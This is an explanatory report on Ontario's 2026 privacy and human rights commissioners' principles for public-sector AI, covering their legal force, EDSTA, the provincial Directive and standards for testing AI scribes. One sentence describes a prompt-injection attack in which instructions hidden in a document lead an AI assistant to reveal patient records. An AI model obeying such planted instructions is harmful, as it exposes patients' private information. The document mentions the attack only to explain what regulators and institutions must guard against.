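# The Ontario privacy and human rights commissions' principles for the responsible use of AI

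## The two watchdogs and the document they issued

On 21 January 2026 two public watchdogs in Ontario, Canada's most populous province, jointly published a set of principles for the use of artificial intelligence by public bodies. They were the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), who oversees the province's access-to-information and privacy laws, and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), which works against discrimination. They wrote the IPC and OHRC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the Principles) for the provincial government and the broader public sector, meaning publicly funded bodies outside the ministries such as hospitals, universities and school boards. The six principles are, in short:

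- Valid and reliable: the system does its job accurately and consistently, and independent testing bears this out.
- Safe: the institution watches for harm and switches the system off when it becomes unsafe.
- Privacy protective: the institution has legal authority for the personal information it uses, takes no more than it needs, and builds in protection from the start.
- Human rights affirming: the institution prevents and remedies discrimination, including the kind that comes from treating everyone alike.
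- Transparent: people can find out that a system is in use, how it works and why it produced a given result.
- Accountable: someone in particular answers for the system, a human can step in, and an independent body can review it.

The two bodies write that the Principles "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI. In a Radio-Canada broadcast transcribed in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Interview on Principles for the Responsible Use of AI in Ontario* (2026), privacy commissioner Patricia Kosseim similarly described them as guidelines that set out what the regulators expect.

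### Two regulators with different laws

Kosseim is an officer of the Legislature. The Legislative Assembly appoints the commissioner, who reports to it and is independent of the government of the day. The office dates from 1987. Its main work, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Role and Mandate*, is settling disputes over access to records, investigating privacy complaints and commenting on proposed laws and programs.

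Most of that work falls under three statutes. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) gives people a right to see government records and limits what public bodies may do with personal information. It covers ministries, most provincial agencies, universities, colleges and, since 2012, hospitals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario*. A municipal counterpart does the same for local bodies such as city governments, police, school boards and transit commissions. The 2004 Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) governs health information held by care providers.

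In April 2026, after the Principles came out, the legislature narrowed FIPPA by excluding records held by ministers and their offices, as JURIST's *Ontario passes law shielding provincial ministers' records from information requests* (2026) reported. Chaudhary (2026), in *Amendments to MFIPPA and FIPPA Passed*, notes that the change applies retroactively. If only a minister's office holds a record about an AI system, the public can no longer obtain it through an ordinary request.

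The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), which dates from 1961, is the older of the two watchdogs. It is also closer to government, as an arm's-length agency. Its chief commissioner in January 2026 was Patricia DeGuire. It works under the Human Rights Code (the Code), which forbids discrimination on 17 grounds in five areas of life, including employment, housing and services. The Code binds private companies as well as public bodies. The OHRC does not handle individual complaints, but it can open public inquiries, bring cases about systemic discrimination and intervene in other people's cases.

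One AI system can easily raise questions for both. If a university films students during an exam and uses software to search the video for cheating, the IPC can ask whether the university had the right to collect the footage. If the software flags disabled students more often than others, that raises a question under the Code. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles* that AI issues do not fall neatly to any single regulator.

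### From a call for binding rules to a set of principles

The IPC and OHRC had worked together on AI once before. On 25 May 2023, in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023), they urged the provincial government to write a "binding set of robust and granular rules" for AI in the public sector. They praised the government's 2021 Trustworthy AI Framework, which included draft principles and guidelines, as a foundation for such rules.

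One of their reasons was that AI systems often run on immense amounts of personal information, which may have been collected unlawfully. Even after names and other identifiers are removed, a system can still learn old biases from what remains. Its conclusions may be hard to understand or challenge, and generative AI can produce content that is wrong. The two bodies also pointed out that the major laws then in draft, the European Union's AI Act and Canada's federal Bill C-27, would not cover Ontario's public sector, which left Ontario to write any rules itself.

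They also promised to identify guiding principles together, and did so in the 2026 document. The 2023 statement said that binding rules should address safety, privacy, accountability, transparency and human rights. Of the 2026 principles, only validity and reliability is missing from that list. The two bodies may have taken it from the Ontario government's AI Directive of December 2024, which has a principle of almost the same name.

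A second forerunner came on 7 December 2023, when Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities, including the IPC, issued nine principles for generative AI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) applies the duties of Canadian privacy law, from legal authority and consent to accuracy and security, to systems that generate text, images or code. The authorities said that the nine principles would not bind them in any particular investigation. The document addresses discrimination in a "special consideration" about vulnerable groups, and Kosseim stressed the issue in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Ontario joins Canada's privacy regulators to launch principles* (2023). The Principles of 2026 go beyond this privacy document by applying to every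 kind of AI and giving discrimination law equal standing with privacy law.

In 2024 Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which allows the government to regulate AI across the public sector, but by January 2026 there were still no binding regulations on AI. In Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence*, Kosseim and DeGuire gave this delay as the reason their guidance was "urgent and pressing". There were still none in March 2026, when the government filed its first two regulations under the act, according to Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026).

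Each commissioner also had her own reason. Kosseim said institutions were already using AI and complaints were already arriving, including one from university students about AI software that monitored them during an exam. Scassa notes that the IPC has also investigated AI scribes, which record a medical visit and draft the clinical note, and campus vending machines with face detection. Kosseim felt it was urgent "to remind institutions of existing obligations" because, in her view, privacy and human rights law already applied to AI, with or without new regulations. DeGuire argued that "an ounce of prevention is better than a pound of cure." Biased systems could unintentionally harm historically marginalized people, so she preferred to prepare institutions beforehand.

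The IPC and OHRC also wanted to add detail to what the government already had. In their letter to the head of Ontario's public service, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, they compared the Principles with the Directive and presented the Principles as more specific. Scassa sees the Principles as filling a gap that the province left. That seems right, though Kosseim did not regard them as a substitute for regulations, which she told Global News she hoped for "sooner rather than later" because they would be binding.

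### What counts as an AI system

The two bodies adopted the definition of an AI system in the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024). It covers any machine-based system that has an explicit or implicit objective and "infers" from its input to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The government can add other kinds of system by regulation.

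Most of this definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the OECD explanation that the Principles cite, a system "infers" when it runs an input through one or more models and computes an output, as an image recognizer does when it turns the pixels of a photograph into a label. An objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly. It is implicit when it underlies a set of rules, or when the system acquires it in training, as a language model does from human writing and feedback.

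Ontario's wording differs slightly from that of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which says a system infers "how to generate" its outputs. The OECD intends this phrase to cover building a model as well as using it. It is hard to think of a system that would count as AI under only one of the definitions, and the IPC and OHRC treat the two as consistent.

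The resulting definition is very broad. A hospital's spam filter takes in an email, predicts whether it is junk and moves it to another folder. The two bodies name spam filters among the systems covered, though few people would call them AI today. An exam proctoring tool takes in video of a student and predicts which moments look like cheating, and its output can lead a professor to open a misconduct case. A chatbot on a city's website takes in a question and generates content, which a resident may act on. All three are AI systems, and an institution should hold them to the same six principles.

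The OECD's *What is AI?* acknowledges that no clear line separates AI from other software. Even a system that follows rules written by hand can qualify as AI. It suggests that anyone applying the definition in a particular setting may need extra criteria to narrow it. The Principles include no such criteria. The commissions call them "scalable" and ask for stronger protection where an automated decision is high-risk, but they do not define high risk or specify when a system is too trivial to count. A hospital, for example, has to decide for itself how much testing its spam filter needs.

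### Roles and stages

The two bodies want institutions to check a system against the relevant principles at each stage of its life, according to their role as developer, provider or user. A provider is anyone who develops or trains an AI system or puts one on the market. The document does not define "developer" separately, and the term largely overlaps with "provider". A user is a staff member or agent who relies on the system at work but did not design or supply it. For example, a doctor is the user of a diagnostic tool, and the patient is someone the system affects.

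The definition of a provider comes almost word for word from the generative AI principles of December 2023, but the two documents divide the roles differently. In 2023 the privacy authorities counted an organization that buys a model and trains it further on its own data as one that uses AI. The 2026 wording makes training part of development, so a hospital that did this would seem to be a provider too, with more responsibilities. The 2023 document recognized that one organization can play several roles at once, and the Principles should probably be read the same way.

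To see how the roles and the five stages fit together, suppose a town clears snow for residents who cannot do it themselves. After a storm, it receives more requests than its crews can handle and wants software to put the most urgent first.

The first stage is design, data and modeling, when the people building the system decide on its objective and assumptions, gather and check data, and train a model. The town decides that a request is urgent if the resident cannot safely leave home. It hires a company, the provider, to train a model on requests from three past winters, which staff had sorted by hand. This immediately raises the privacy question of whether the town may reuse those requests for this purpose.

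In the next stage, verification and validation, developers measure the model against its objective. The company has held back 200 old requests, 40 of which staff had marked urgent. The model flags 34 of the 40 and misses six (false negatives). It also marks ten of the other 160 as urgent (false positives). The town finds this acceptable.

The third stage is deployment, when the system goes into use. From November it ranks each new request, and a clerk, who is the user, sends out crews in that order.

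The problem appears during the operation and monitoring stage. In January the clerk notices that very short requests keep ending up at the bottom of the list. Clerks had typed out the old requests in full from phone calls, but residents now fill in a web form themselves, and those who struggle with English or typing write only a few words. The test in the second stage could not have caught this because it used the old requests. The town sends the system back to the first stage for new data and retraining, which the Principles expressly allow.

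The last stage is decommissioning, which happens when a system reaches the end of its life or keeps producing unexpected outputs that nobody can correct. Two winters later, the town redesigns the program, the rankings stop making sense, and the company cannot fix them. The town retires the system but keeps the model, the data and the past rankings for as long as the law requires, so a resident who waited four days for a plow can still find out why. The two bodies took the first four stages from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* and added the fifth. The OECD's current Recommendation also includes retirement.

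### Six principles of equal rank

The two bodies describe the six principles as "interconnected and of equal importance". The snow-clearing system shows how they connect. Its ranking is unreliable because it fails people who write little, and it may also be discriminatory if many of those people have disabilities or are recent immigrants. The town learned of the fault only because a person was watching the results.

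Equal importance is harder to apply, because the Principles give an institution no rule for choosing between two principles that conflict. To learn whether its ranking disadvantages people with disabilities or people of a particular ethnic origin, the town has to know which residents belong to those groups. That means collecting sensitive information, but the privacy principle limits the town to what the purpose requires. The town could argue that checking for discrimination is a legitimate purpose. A resident could fairly reply that nobody should have to state their ethnic origin to get a path cleared.

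The OECD does much the same in its Recommendation, where it calls the principles "complementary" and says they should be read as a whole. The privacy authorities went a little further, at least on one conflict, when they wrote in December 2023 that altering a dataset to correct a known bias may be preferable to using the original, accurate one. In the 2026 text, the two bodies ask institutions in a single sentence to adjust training data for bias and to ensure accurate outputs, but do not say what to do when the two conflict. The institution has to make that choice itself and, under the accountability principle, record it.

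## Whom the principles cover and what legal force they have

The IPC and OHRC wrote the Principles for public bodies, but some have read them more broadly. Global News reported that the document would also help the private sector decide how to deploy AI. In *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper told its clients that the audience was simply organizations that develop and use AI. The confusion is understandable because the two bodies' press release, published by the OHRC as *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles* (2026), refers to helping "organizations", and parts of the Principles address developers and vendors, most of which are private companies.

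The IPC and OHRC wrote the Principles for the public sector. In the preface, they stress responsible AI adoption "by the Ontario public sector and the broader public sector" and encourage "institutions" to adopt the Principles. The OHRC told Global News that private firms could take the document as an example.

They did not define the broader public sector either. The closest thing to a definition is the list of "public sector entities" in EDSTA, the 2024 Ontario act that supplied their definition of AI. The list covers every institution under FIPPA or its municipal counterpart except the Legislative Assembly, plus school boards and children's aid societies. A children's aid society is a non-profit corporation that investigates child abuse and neglect, and FIPPA does not apply to it. But it is publicly funded and appears on the EDSTA list, so the Principles are probably meant for a society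 that uses software to predict which children are in danger.

### How the law reaches private companies

If a supermarket chain uses software to sort job applications and it ranks older applicants lower, the Code's ban on age discrimination in employment applies, even though the Principles are not addressed to the chain. A rejected applicant can bring a case. The OHRC would probably reason about the software much as it does in the Principles, because the law on discrimination is the same for a supermarket as for a hospital. Ontario employers must now also tell jobseekers if they use AI in hiring, and DeGuire told Global News that the OHRC wants broader safeguards there.

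Ontario has no general privacy statute for private companies. A federal act, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, covers most of the personal information they handle in the course of business, and the federal privacy commissioner, not the IPC, oversees it. The act protects employees and job applicants only in federally regulated industries such as banking and airlines, so it does not cover job applications at a supermarket. The applicant in the example could complain of discrimination but would have little to rely on in privacy law.

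The federal rules may soon change. The federal government introduced a privacy bill in June 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). *Faster AI, tighter data, and the CIO in the middle* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Bill C-36 tightens the rules on companies' data. Ontario's public bodies would still fall under provincial law.

Health care is the main exception to this division. PHIPA applies to anyone who provides care, including family doctors in private practice, pharmacies and private clinics, and the IPC oversees them all. A doctor who uses an AI scribe to record patients is therefore subject to IPC oversight even if no public body employs her.

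In *Ontario's new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*, Cardy (2025) advised companies that sell AI to the public sector to expect public bodies to pass on their new duties through contracts. A university can't explain why its proctoring software flagged a student if the vendor won't say how the software works. Before signing, the university has to make the vendor promise to hand over documentation, report faults and limit what it does with students' data. The IPC and OHRC ask vendors directly to design and describe their systems so that institutions can understand them, but the contract makes this enforceable. Contracts work better for a provincial ministry than for a small town, which has little bargaining power with a large software company.

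A public body remains responsible for an AI system it buys. Under EDSTA, its "use" of AI includes using a system that a third party developed for it or one that is publicly available. For example, a city clerk who pastes a resident's letter into a free chatbot to draft a reply is using AI on behalf of the city.

### What a non-binding text can do

An institution does not break the law merely by ignoring the Principles. DLA Piper calls them non-binding, and Torys' *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) notes that they "do not necessarily place additional legal obligations" on organizations. They carry weight because the IPC and OHRC have promised to use them when assessing how an organization has adopted AI.

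That promise matters because many duties in privacy law are general. FIPPA, for example, requires an institution to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it uses is accurate, but it does not specify which steps are reasonable for software that estimates whether a student is cheating. If a student complains, the IPC has to decide, and it has now published its view that the system should pass an assessment before anyone relies on it and be checked regularly afterwards. In their letter to the head of the public service, the IPC and OHRC add that institutions should verify performance independently "rather than relying on assumptions or vendor assurances."

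A university with good test results can produce them, but one that relied on the vendor's brochure will have to explain why that was reasonable when the regulator had warned that it wouldn't be. The legal duty still comes from FIPPA, and the IPC would have to find a breach of FIPPA before it could order anything, but the university can no longer claim that it didn't know what the regulator expected. Scassa similarly reads the document as a guide to what organizations should do to make sure their systems comply with the law.

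The Principles have a weaker effect in human rights law. If a party asks, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, which decides discrimination cases, must consider a policy that the OHRC has formally approved under the Code. Nothing in the Principles presents them as such a policy. A party could still cite them, but the Tribunal would probably be free to give them no weight.

An institution therefore has reason to ask which sentences merely repeat the law. These three do:

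- An institution needs clear legal authority to collect, keep and use personal information. FIPPA, its municipal counterpart and PHIPA already require this.
- Institutions must prevent and remedy discrimination. The Code already forbids it, whether a clerk or a program does the sorting, and whether or not anyone intended it.
- Government bodies must respect freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and association. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, already guarantees these. A police force that used AI to track people at protests could face a Charter challenge even if nobody had written the Principles.

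Other sentences ask for more than the law does:

- AI systems must meet independent testing standards. No Ontario statute sets such standards for AI in general, and the IPC and OHRC do not name any.
- People should be able to opt out of a high-risk automated decision and have a human decide instead. Ontario's privacy statutes contain no such right.
- An independent body should have the authority to enforce the Principles themselves. No such body exists, and a hospital cannot create one. Only the legislature could, so this sentence is really advice to the government.

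The principles' use of "must" and "should" does not reliably show what the law requires. The IPC and OHRC write that institutions "must" notify people who are interacting with an AI system, although no general Ontario statute yet requires this of a hospital or a city. Privacy impact assessments, which are written studies of a project's risks to personal information, are only something institutions "should" carry out, but FIPPA has required them of provincial institutions since July 2025.

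Some of what the principles recommend is law for certain institutions but only advice for others. Cardy points out that the 2025 changes to FIPPA do not apply to municipal institutions, so a university has to write a privacy impact assessment, while a town that buys identical software does not. The recommended protection for whistleblowers is only partly law. FIPPA now protects people who report breaches of privacy law, but the IPC and OHRC want protection for anyone who reports that an AI system breaks a legal, technical or policy requirement.

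The Principles do not mark which of the things they call for are required by law. This matters only to institutions that cannot afford to do everything, because they have to meet their legal duties first.

### What the two bodies can enforce

The IPC has long been able to order institutions to release records, stop collecting personal information unlawfully and destroy information they should not have collected. Bill 194, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), created EDSTA and amended FIPPA. It also gave the IPC new order-making powers, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought one group of the FIPPA amendments into force on 29 January 2025 and the rest on 1 July.

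Since July 2025, the IPC has been able to review how a provincial institution collects, uses, keeps and protects personal information without waiting for a complaint. If it finds a breach, it can order the institution to stop or change the practice. For example, if a university lawfully records an exam but then lets the vendor train its software on the footage, the IPC can now order the university to end this. Previously it could only have recommended that the university do so, because the fault lay in the use of the footage and not in its collection.

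The old rules still apply to cities, police services and school boards. The snow-clearing town falls under the municipal statute, so the IPC could order it to stop collecting information it had no right to collect. If the town collected the requests properly but then improperly reused them to train a model, the IPC could only make a recommendation. Cardy notes that the IPC has asked the government to give municipal residents the same protections. The IPC's powers are strongest in health care, where PHIPA allows it to issue orders and, since 2024, impose penalties of up to $500,000 on an organization.

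None of these powers covers an AI system that handles no personal information. If a city's chatbot gives residents the wrong dates for garbage collection, it fails to meet the principle of validity and reliability, but the city has not broken privacy law, so the IPC cannot issue an order.

The OHRC cannot make binding orders. The letter to the head of the public service lists the OHRC's tools as education, policy development, public inquiries and litigation. In an inquiry, it can request documents and question people, and it publishes findings and recommendations. This can take years. The inquiry into racial discrimination by the Toronto police, for example, ran from 2017 to 2023. To get a binding result, the OHRC must bring a case to the Human Rights Tribunal or join someone else's. The Tribunal can award compensation and order an organization to change what it does, but neither the IPC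 nor the Tribunal can order an institution to comply with the Principles themselves.

### An AI law without AI rules

EDSTA was supposed to supply the binding rules. The order in council brought all of its operative sections into force on 29 January 2025, including those on AI. But the AI duties apply only to public bodies that the government has "prescribed", meaning named in a regulation, and only in prescribed circumstances. The government has not prescribed any, so the duties do not bind any public body.

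A prescribed body would have to tell the public about its use of AI, set up an accountability framework and take steps to manage the risks. In some circumstances it would also have to put a person in charge of overseeing the system. Regulations could limit a system to certain purposes, ban a use outright or exempt particular bodies from having to tell the public. These duties are substantial on paper, but almost every detail is left for later, including which hospitals and universities the rules would cover.

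The act gives the government no quick way to fill the gap, because its part on AI does not let the responsible minister issue binding directives. Without making a regulation, the minister can issue such directives to public bodies on cyber security, and to school boards and children's aid societies on technology for children.

Even with full regulations, EDSTA would do little for someone harmed by an AI system. The act contains no penalties and gives the IPC no role in enforcing it. A public body's failure to comply does not invalidate its decisions, and the act creates no duty of care that a person could sue on. If the government banned the use of AI to choose tenants for social housing and a city used it anyway, an applicant whom the software rejected could not overturn the decision on the basis of that breach alone. She would have to rely on privacy law, the Code or the general rules of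 fair procedure. Where EDSTA conflicts with another statute, the other statute prevails.

The government filed two regulations under the act in March 2026, and both took effect on 1 July 2026. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) covers cyber security at colleges, universities, many public hospitals, school boards and children's aid societies. It does not cover cities or ministries. Each institution must name a senior manager as its contact, assess its defences within a year and at least every two years after that, and report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) covers only school boards. When a board passes a pupil's digital information to an outside software company, it must tell the parents what it is disclosing, on what legal authority and for what purpose. Pupils aged 16 and 17 receive the notice themselves.

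Neither regulation addresses AI, but both can apply when AI is used. A school board that buys an AI reading tutor must notify parents if the company that provides it receives their children's information, but the notice need not mention that the tutor uses AI. A hospital might have to report an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that cause an AI assistant to reveal patient records, if the damage was serious enough.

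At a conference in the spring of 2026, Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, described that kind of attack, known as prompt injection, among other dangers. Urosevic (2026) reported in April, in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*, that he called EDSTA "highly laudable" but "no more than an empty shell". He argued that the key protections would have to come from regulations or standards, and advised institutions to follow the Principles and the guidance of Canada's other privacy commissioners until then. The IPC had already asked for some of what he recommended in its decision on exam proctoring at McMaster University, such as clear contract terms on whether a vendor may train on personal information.

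Parsons's description of the act was accurate for AI and still is eight months later. It fits the cyber security part less well, because the government had filed that regulation in March. The IPC had also anticipated the problem. According to Cardy, it sent the government extensive comments on Bill 194 during consultation, but the final version did not address its concerns.

According to a September 2026 entry on the Government of Ontario's act in an OECD policy database, this sort of law provides a durable foundation while leaving room to refine the requirements as technology changes. That is a fair point about technical standards, since a detailed testing rule from 2024 would already look outdated. But it doesn't explain why there is still no simple rule requiring hospitals and cities to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The government has required this of its own ministries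 since December 2024, and new models would not make the rule outdated.

The Government of Ontario has not promised a date. In the summer of 2026, its web page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* listed only the two existing regulations. On another page, *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, it promised to keep consulting "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector." The OECD entry likewise describes the act's benefits as expected "if regulations are approved".

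On 30 November 2026, the province released an AI strategy and a "Data Centre Playbook" for judging future investments (Casaletto, *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres*, 2026). The strategy is mainly an economic plan, and one of its goals is for 65% of businesses to adopt AI by 2031. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026) found that the province offered frameworks to build public trust, some of them still to come, but made no commitment to legislate on AI systems. As of early December 2026, then, Ontario has no AI regulation under EDSTA. The privacy regulators have kept asking for binding rules. In October, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators called for laws that would hold AI in health care to the same six principles (*Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds*, 2026).

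### The government's own Directive

Ministries and provincial agencies do have binding rules, set out in the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* (the Directive). The Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, issued the Directive under its power to set rules for running the government. It took effect on 1 December 2024. The IPC and OHRC published the Principles and compared the two documents in January 2026, which some accounts mistakenly give as the Directive's date.

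Before a ministry uses AI, it must write down the problem it wants to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It then identifies and rates the risks, applies controls to match, and continues monitoring. Every year, it reports its uses of AI to the ministry in charge of the Directive, to help that ministry publish a list of them. If the public deals directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or if AI is used in deciding who receives a benefit, the ministry must disclose this and give people a way to ask about it. Provincial agencies have similar duties. Only the Management Board can grant an exemption, and only in exceptional circumstances.

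The government enforces the Directive internally, with deputy ministers and agency heads responsible for compliance and no role for an outside regulator. The Directive's disclosure rules also create no new way to have a decision reviewed. Someone who loses a benefit can ask how the ministry used AI, but has to appeal through existing channels.

In their letter to Michelle DiEmanuele, the Secretary of Cabinet and head of the public service, the IPC and OHRC set the two documents side by side. The main differences are these:

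| Subject | The Directive | The Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Ministries and provincial agencies | The provincial government and the broader public sector |
| Force | Binding within government | Non-binding, but the basis for the IPC's and OHRC's assessments |
| Date | In effect since 1 December 2024 | Published 21 January 2026 |
| Public benefit | AI must benefit the people of Ontario | No separate principle |
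| Whether to use AI | Use must be justified and proportionate to a defined problem | No separate test |
| Performance | The system works as intended throughout its life | Independent testing, in real conditions and for diverse communities |
| Safety | Mostly the security of data | Also life, health, economic security and the environment; switching off unsafe systems |
| Privacy | Proportionate and reasonable use of personal data | Clear legal authority, as little data as possible, protection from the start |
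| Discrimination | Respect for the Code and the Charter; possible discrimination bears on whether to use AI at all | Substantive equality, correction of biased data, no undue targeting of protesters |
| Openness | Information on how the government uses AI | Systems that are visible, understandable, explainable and traceable |
| Responsibility | Human oversight and a way to raise concerns | Also named people, impact assessments, independent review and whistleblower protection |

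The Principles are more detailed than the Directive in most rows, as the IPC and OHRC intended, but on safety the two also differ in substance. The Directive's safety principle is almost entirely about personal and sensitive data. If a ministry chatbot gave dangerous advice about a forest fire without using any such data, it would clearly fail the Principles' safety requirement but would hardly fall under the Directive's.

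The Directive is stronger than the Principles on whether to use AI in the first place, because it calls for a "problem-first, rather than technology-first, approach." For the snow-clearing town, a single question on its web form, "Can you leave your home safely?", might have been enough, without any AI. A ministry in the town's place would have had to consider that option before it started. The Principles would have led the town to test, monitor and repair its model, but they contain no separate instruction to ask whether it needed one.

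The letter only partly acknowledges this. The IPC and OHRC concede that they have no equivalent to the Directive's principle of public benefit, and explain that the public interest underlies all of their work. They pair the requirement that AI be "justified and proportionate" with their own principle of validity and reliability, but comment only on validity and reliability, even though an accurate system can still be unnecessary.

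The gap is smaller where personal information is involved. The Principles limit an institution to the information that its purpose requires, and in the same letter the two bodies describe part of the IPC's job as keeping data use "lawful, necessary, and proportionate". But these limits apply to the data, not to the decision to use AI. The omission may reflect the two regulators' mandates, since neither is responsible for telling a hospital how to solve its problems. A hospital can easily make up for it by borrowing the Directive's question, and the government's web page on EDSTA encourages organizations to use the Directive's principles in their own policies.

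### Comparison with foreign frameworks

The IPC and OHRC designed the Principles to complement international texts, and name the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's ethics guidelines as examples. Both, like the Directive, cover whether AI does any good. The OECD's list, from 2019, opens with a principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. The EU guidelines, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission the same year, include societal and environmental well-being among their seven requirements. Human oversight is another of the seven, while the IPC and OHRC place it under accountability. Privacy is more prominent in the Ontario document, where it has its own principle, than in the OECD's, where it is part of a broader principle on human rights and democratic values.

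The EU guidelines were also voluntary, but the EU followed them with a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties on testing, documentation and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Ontario has passed an act but has not yet written the duties under it.

The principles are closest in wording to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in 2023. The Directive cites NIST for its definition of validity, which calls for "objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements for a specific use. The IPC and OHRC use almost the same words. NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy also resembles theirs, with entries for safety, privacy, transparency and accountability.

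NIST treats validity and reliability as the base on which the other items rest, and it warns organizations to expect trade-offs, for example between privacy and accuracy. It also divides the work into four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. In the mapping part, an organization studies where it would use the system and who might be affected, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.

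## What counts as a valid and reliable system

Under the first principle, an AI system has to be valid, reliable, accurate and robust. The IPC and OHRC give each term its own meaning, and a system can meet one requirement and fail another.

Suppose a school board wants to find the pupils who need extra help with reading, so it buys software that counts how many words each child correctly reads aloud in a minute.

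- Accuracy means that the results are close to the truth. If a teacher counts 92 correct words and the software counts 91, it is accurate.
- Reliability means performing consistently, for a specified time, in the places where the board intends to use the software. If it counts as well in June as it did in September, in the quiet rooms where schools test reading, it is reliable.
- Robustness means keeping up that performance in other conditions. If the software miscounts when the class next door is noisy, or when a child has only recently learned English, it is not robust.
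- Validity means that evidence shows the system meets the requirements of a specified use. Some children read aloud quickly without understanding the story, and the software gives them high scores. It is valid for measuring reading speed but not for finding every child who needs help.

Validity therefore depends on the use. If the board later wants to use the same scores to pick pupils for a gifted program, it needs new evidence that they are valid for that purpose. The IPC and OHRC also warn that a good tool gives poor results when its input is poor. If a teacher files a recording under the wrong child's name, that child's record will be wrong even though the count is right.

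### Where the definitions come from

These definitions closely follow the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definitions quoted in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), though the IPC and OHRC cite no source for them.

| Term | ISO, as quoted by NIST | The Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements for a specific use | The same, plus "independent testing standards" |
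| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Performs consistently, as required, for a specified time in the intended environments |
| Robustness | Maintains its level of performance in a variety of circumstances | The same, particularly where outcomes may differ for Ontario's diverse communities |
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true or accepted values | Results "can be reasonably accepted as being true" |

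The IPC and OHRC replaced "without failure" with "consistently", which is more realistic for AI because no current AI scribe would pass if a single mistake counted as failure. But an institution then has to decide how many mistakes to tolerate. The IPC and OHRC's wording on accuracy leaves a similar gap, because it describes results that someone can reasonably accept, whereas ISO describes a measurable distance. NIST also leaves thresholds to human judgment.

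NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The reading software might count best in quiet rooms if its developer trained it only on clear recordings, but it would do worse in noisy ones.

### Which testing standards an institution could use

The requirement for independent testing standards is the hardest part of the principle to apply, because the IPC and OHRC do not name any. They presumably mean standards written by someone other than the vendor. Objective evidence is evidence that other people can check, such as 300 notes from an AI scribe with the errors in each one listed, rather than the vendor's statement that the scribe is highly accurate.

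In 2026, an institution could draw on several documents:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free and covers every kind of AI. Its guidance on measurement, NIST's *Measure*, advises organizations to start with the most significant risks, choose suitable methods and document whatever they cannot measure. NIST also wants test data to represent the conditions in which people will use the system. It is now revising the framework.
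- ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organization manages AI, including risk assessment and periodic review. NIST has published a table that matches it to its own framework. A vendor can obtain certification under it, but the certificate shows that the vendor has a process, not that its product works.
- ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, explains how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories. It would suit the snow-clearing town, whose software sorted requests into urgent and not urgent. It is less useful for a scribe, which writes free text.

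A general standard for testing AI was still at an early stage in 2025, when NIST circulated its *Outline* of a possible draft and asked readers to point out missing sections.

None of these documents sets a threshold that an AI scribe must meet. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires hospitals and clinics that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their notes. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that the NHS provides no standard method for measuring that rate.

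Their own experiment shows how much the method matters. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model then searched the notes for possible errors and rated their importance. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, tried to refute each error rated important enough to check, and a third model settled ties. After this review, errors remained in 31.3% of the notes.

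The researchers then took about a fifth of the notes and changed only the instruction to one of the reviewers. The reviewer flagged 28% of these notes when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 97% of the same notes when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

If one AI scribe vendor reports errors in 5% of notes and another in 30%, a hospital can't tell which product is better unless both measured errors the same way. Results from published studies are also hard to compare. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, cites a study that found errors in 70% of draft notes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six scribes for primary care, found that every product left something out but still rated them all good or excellent.

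An institution could adopt the method of Fox and colleagues, who have released it in full. Running it on their 565 notes cost about $530 in AI model fees. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools, so they stand to gain from more testing, but they did not test any of their own products. The institution should settle on its method and the error rate it will accept before it sees any results.

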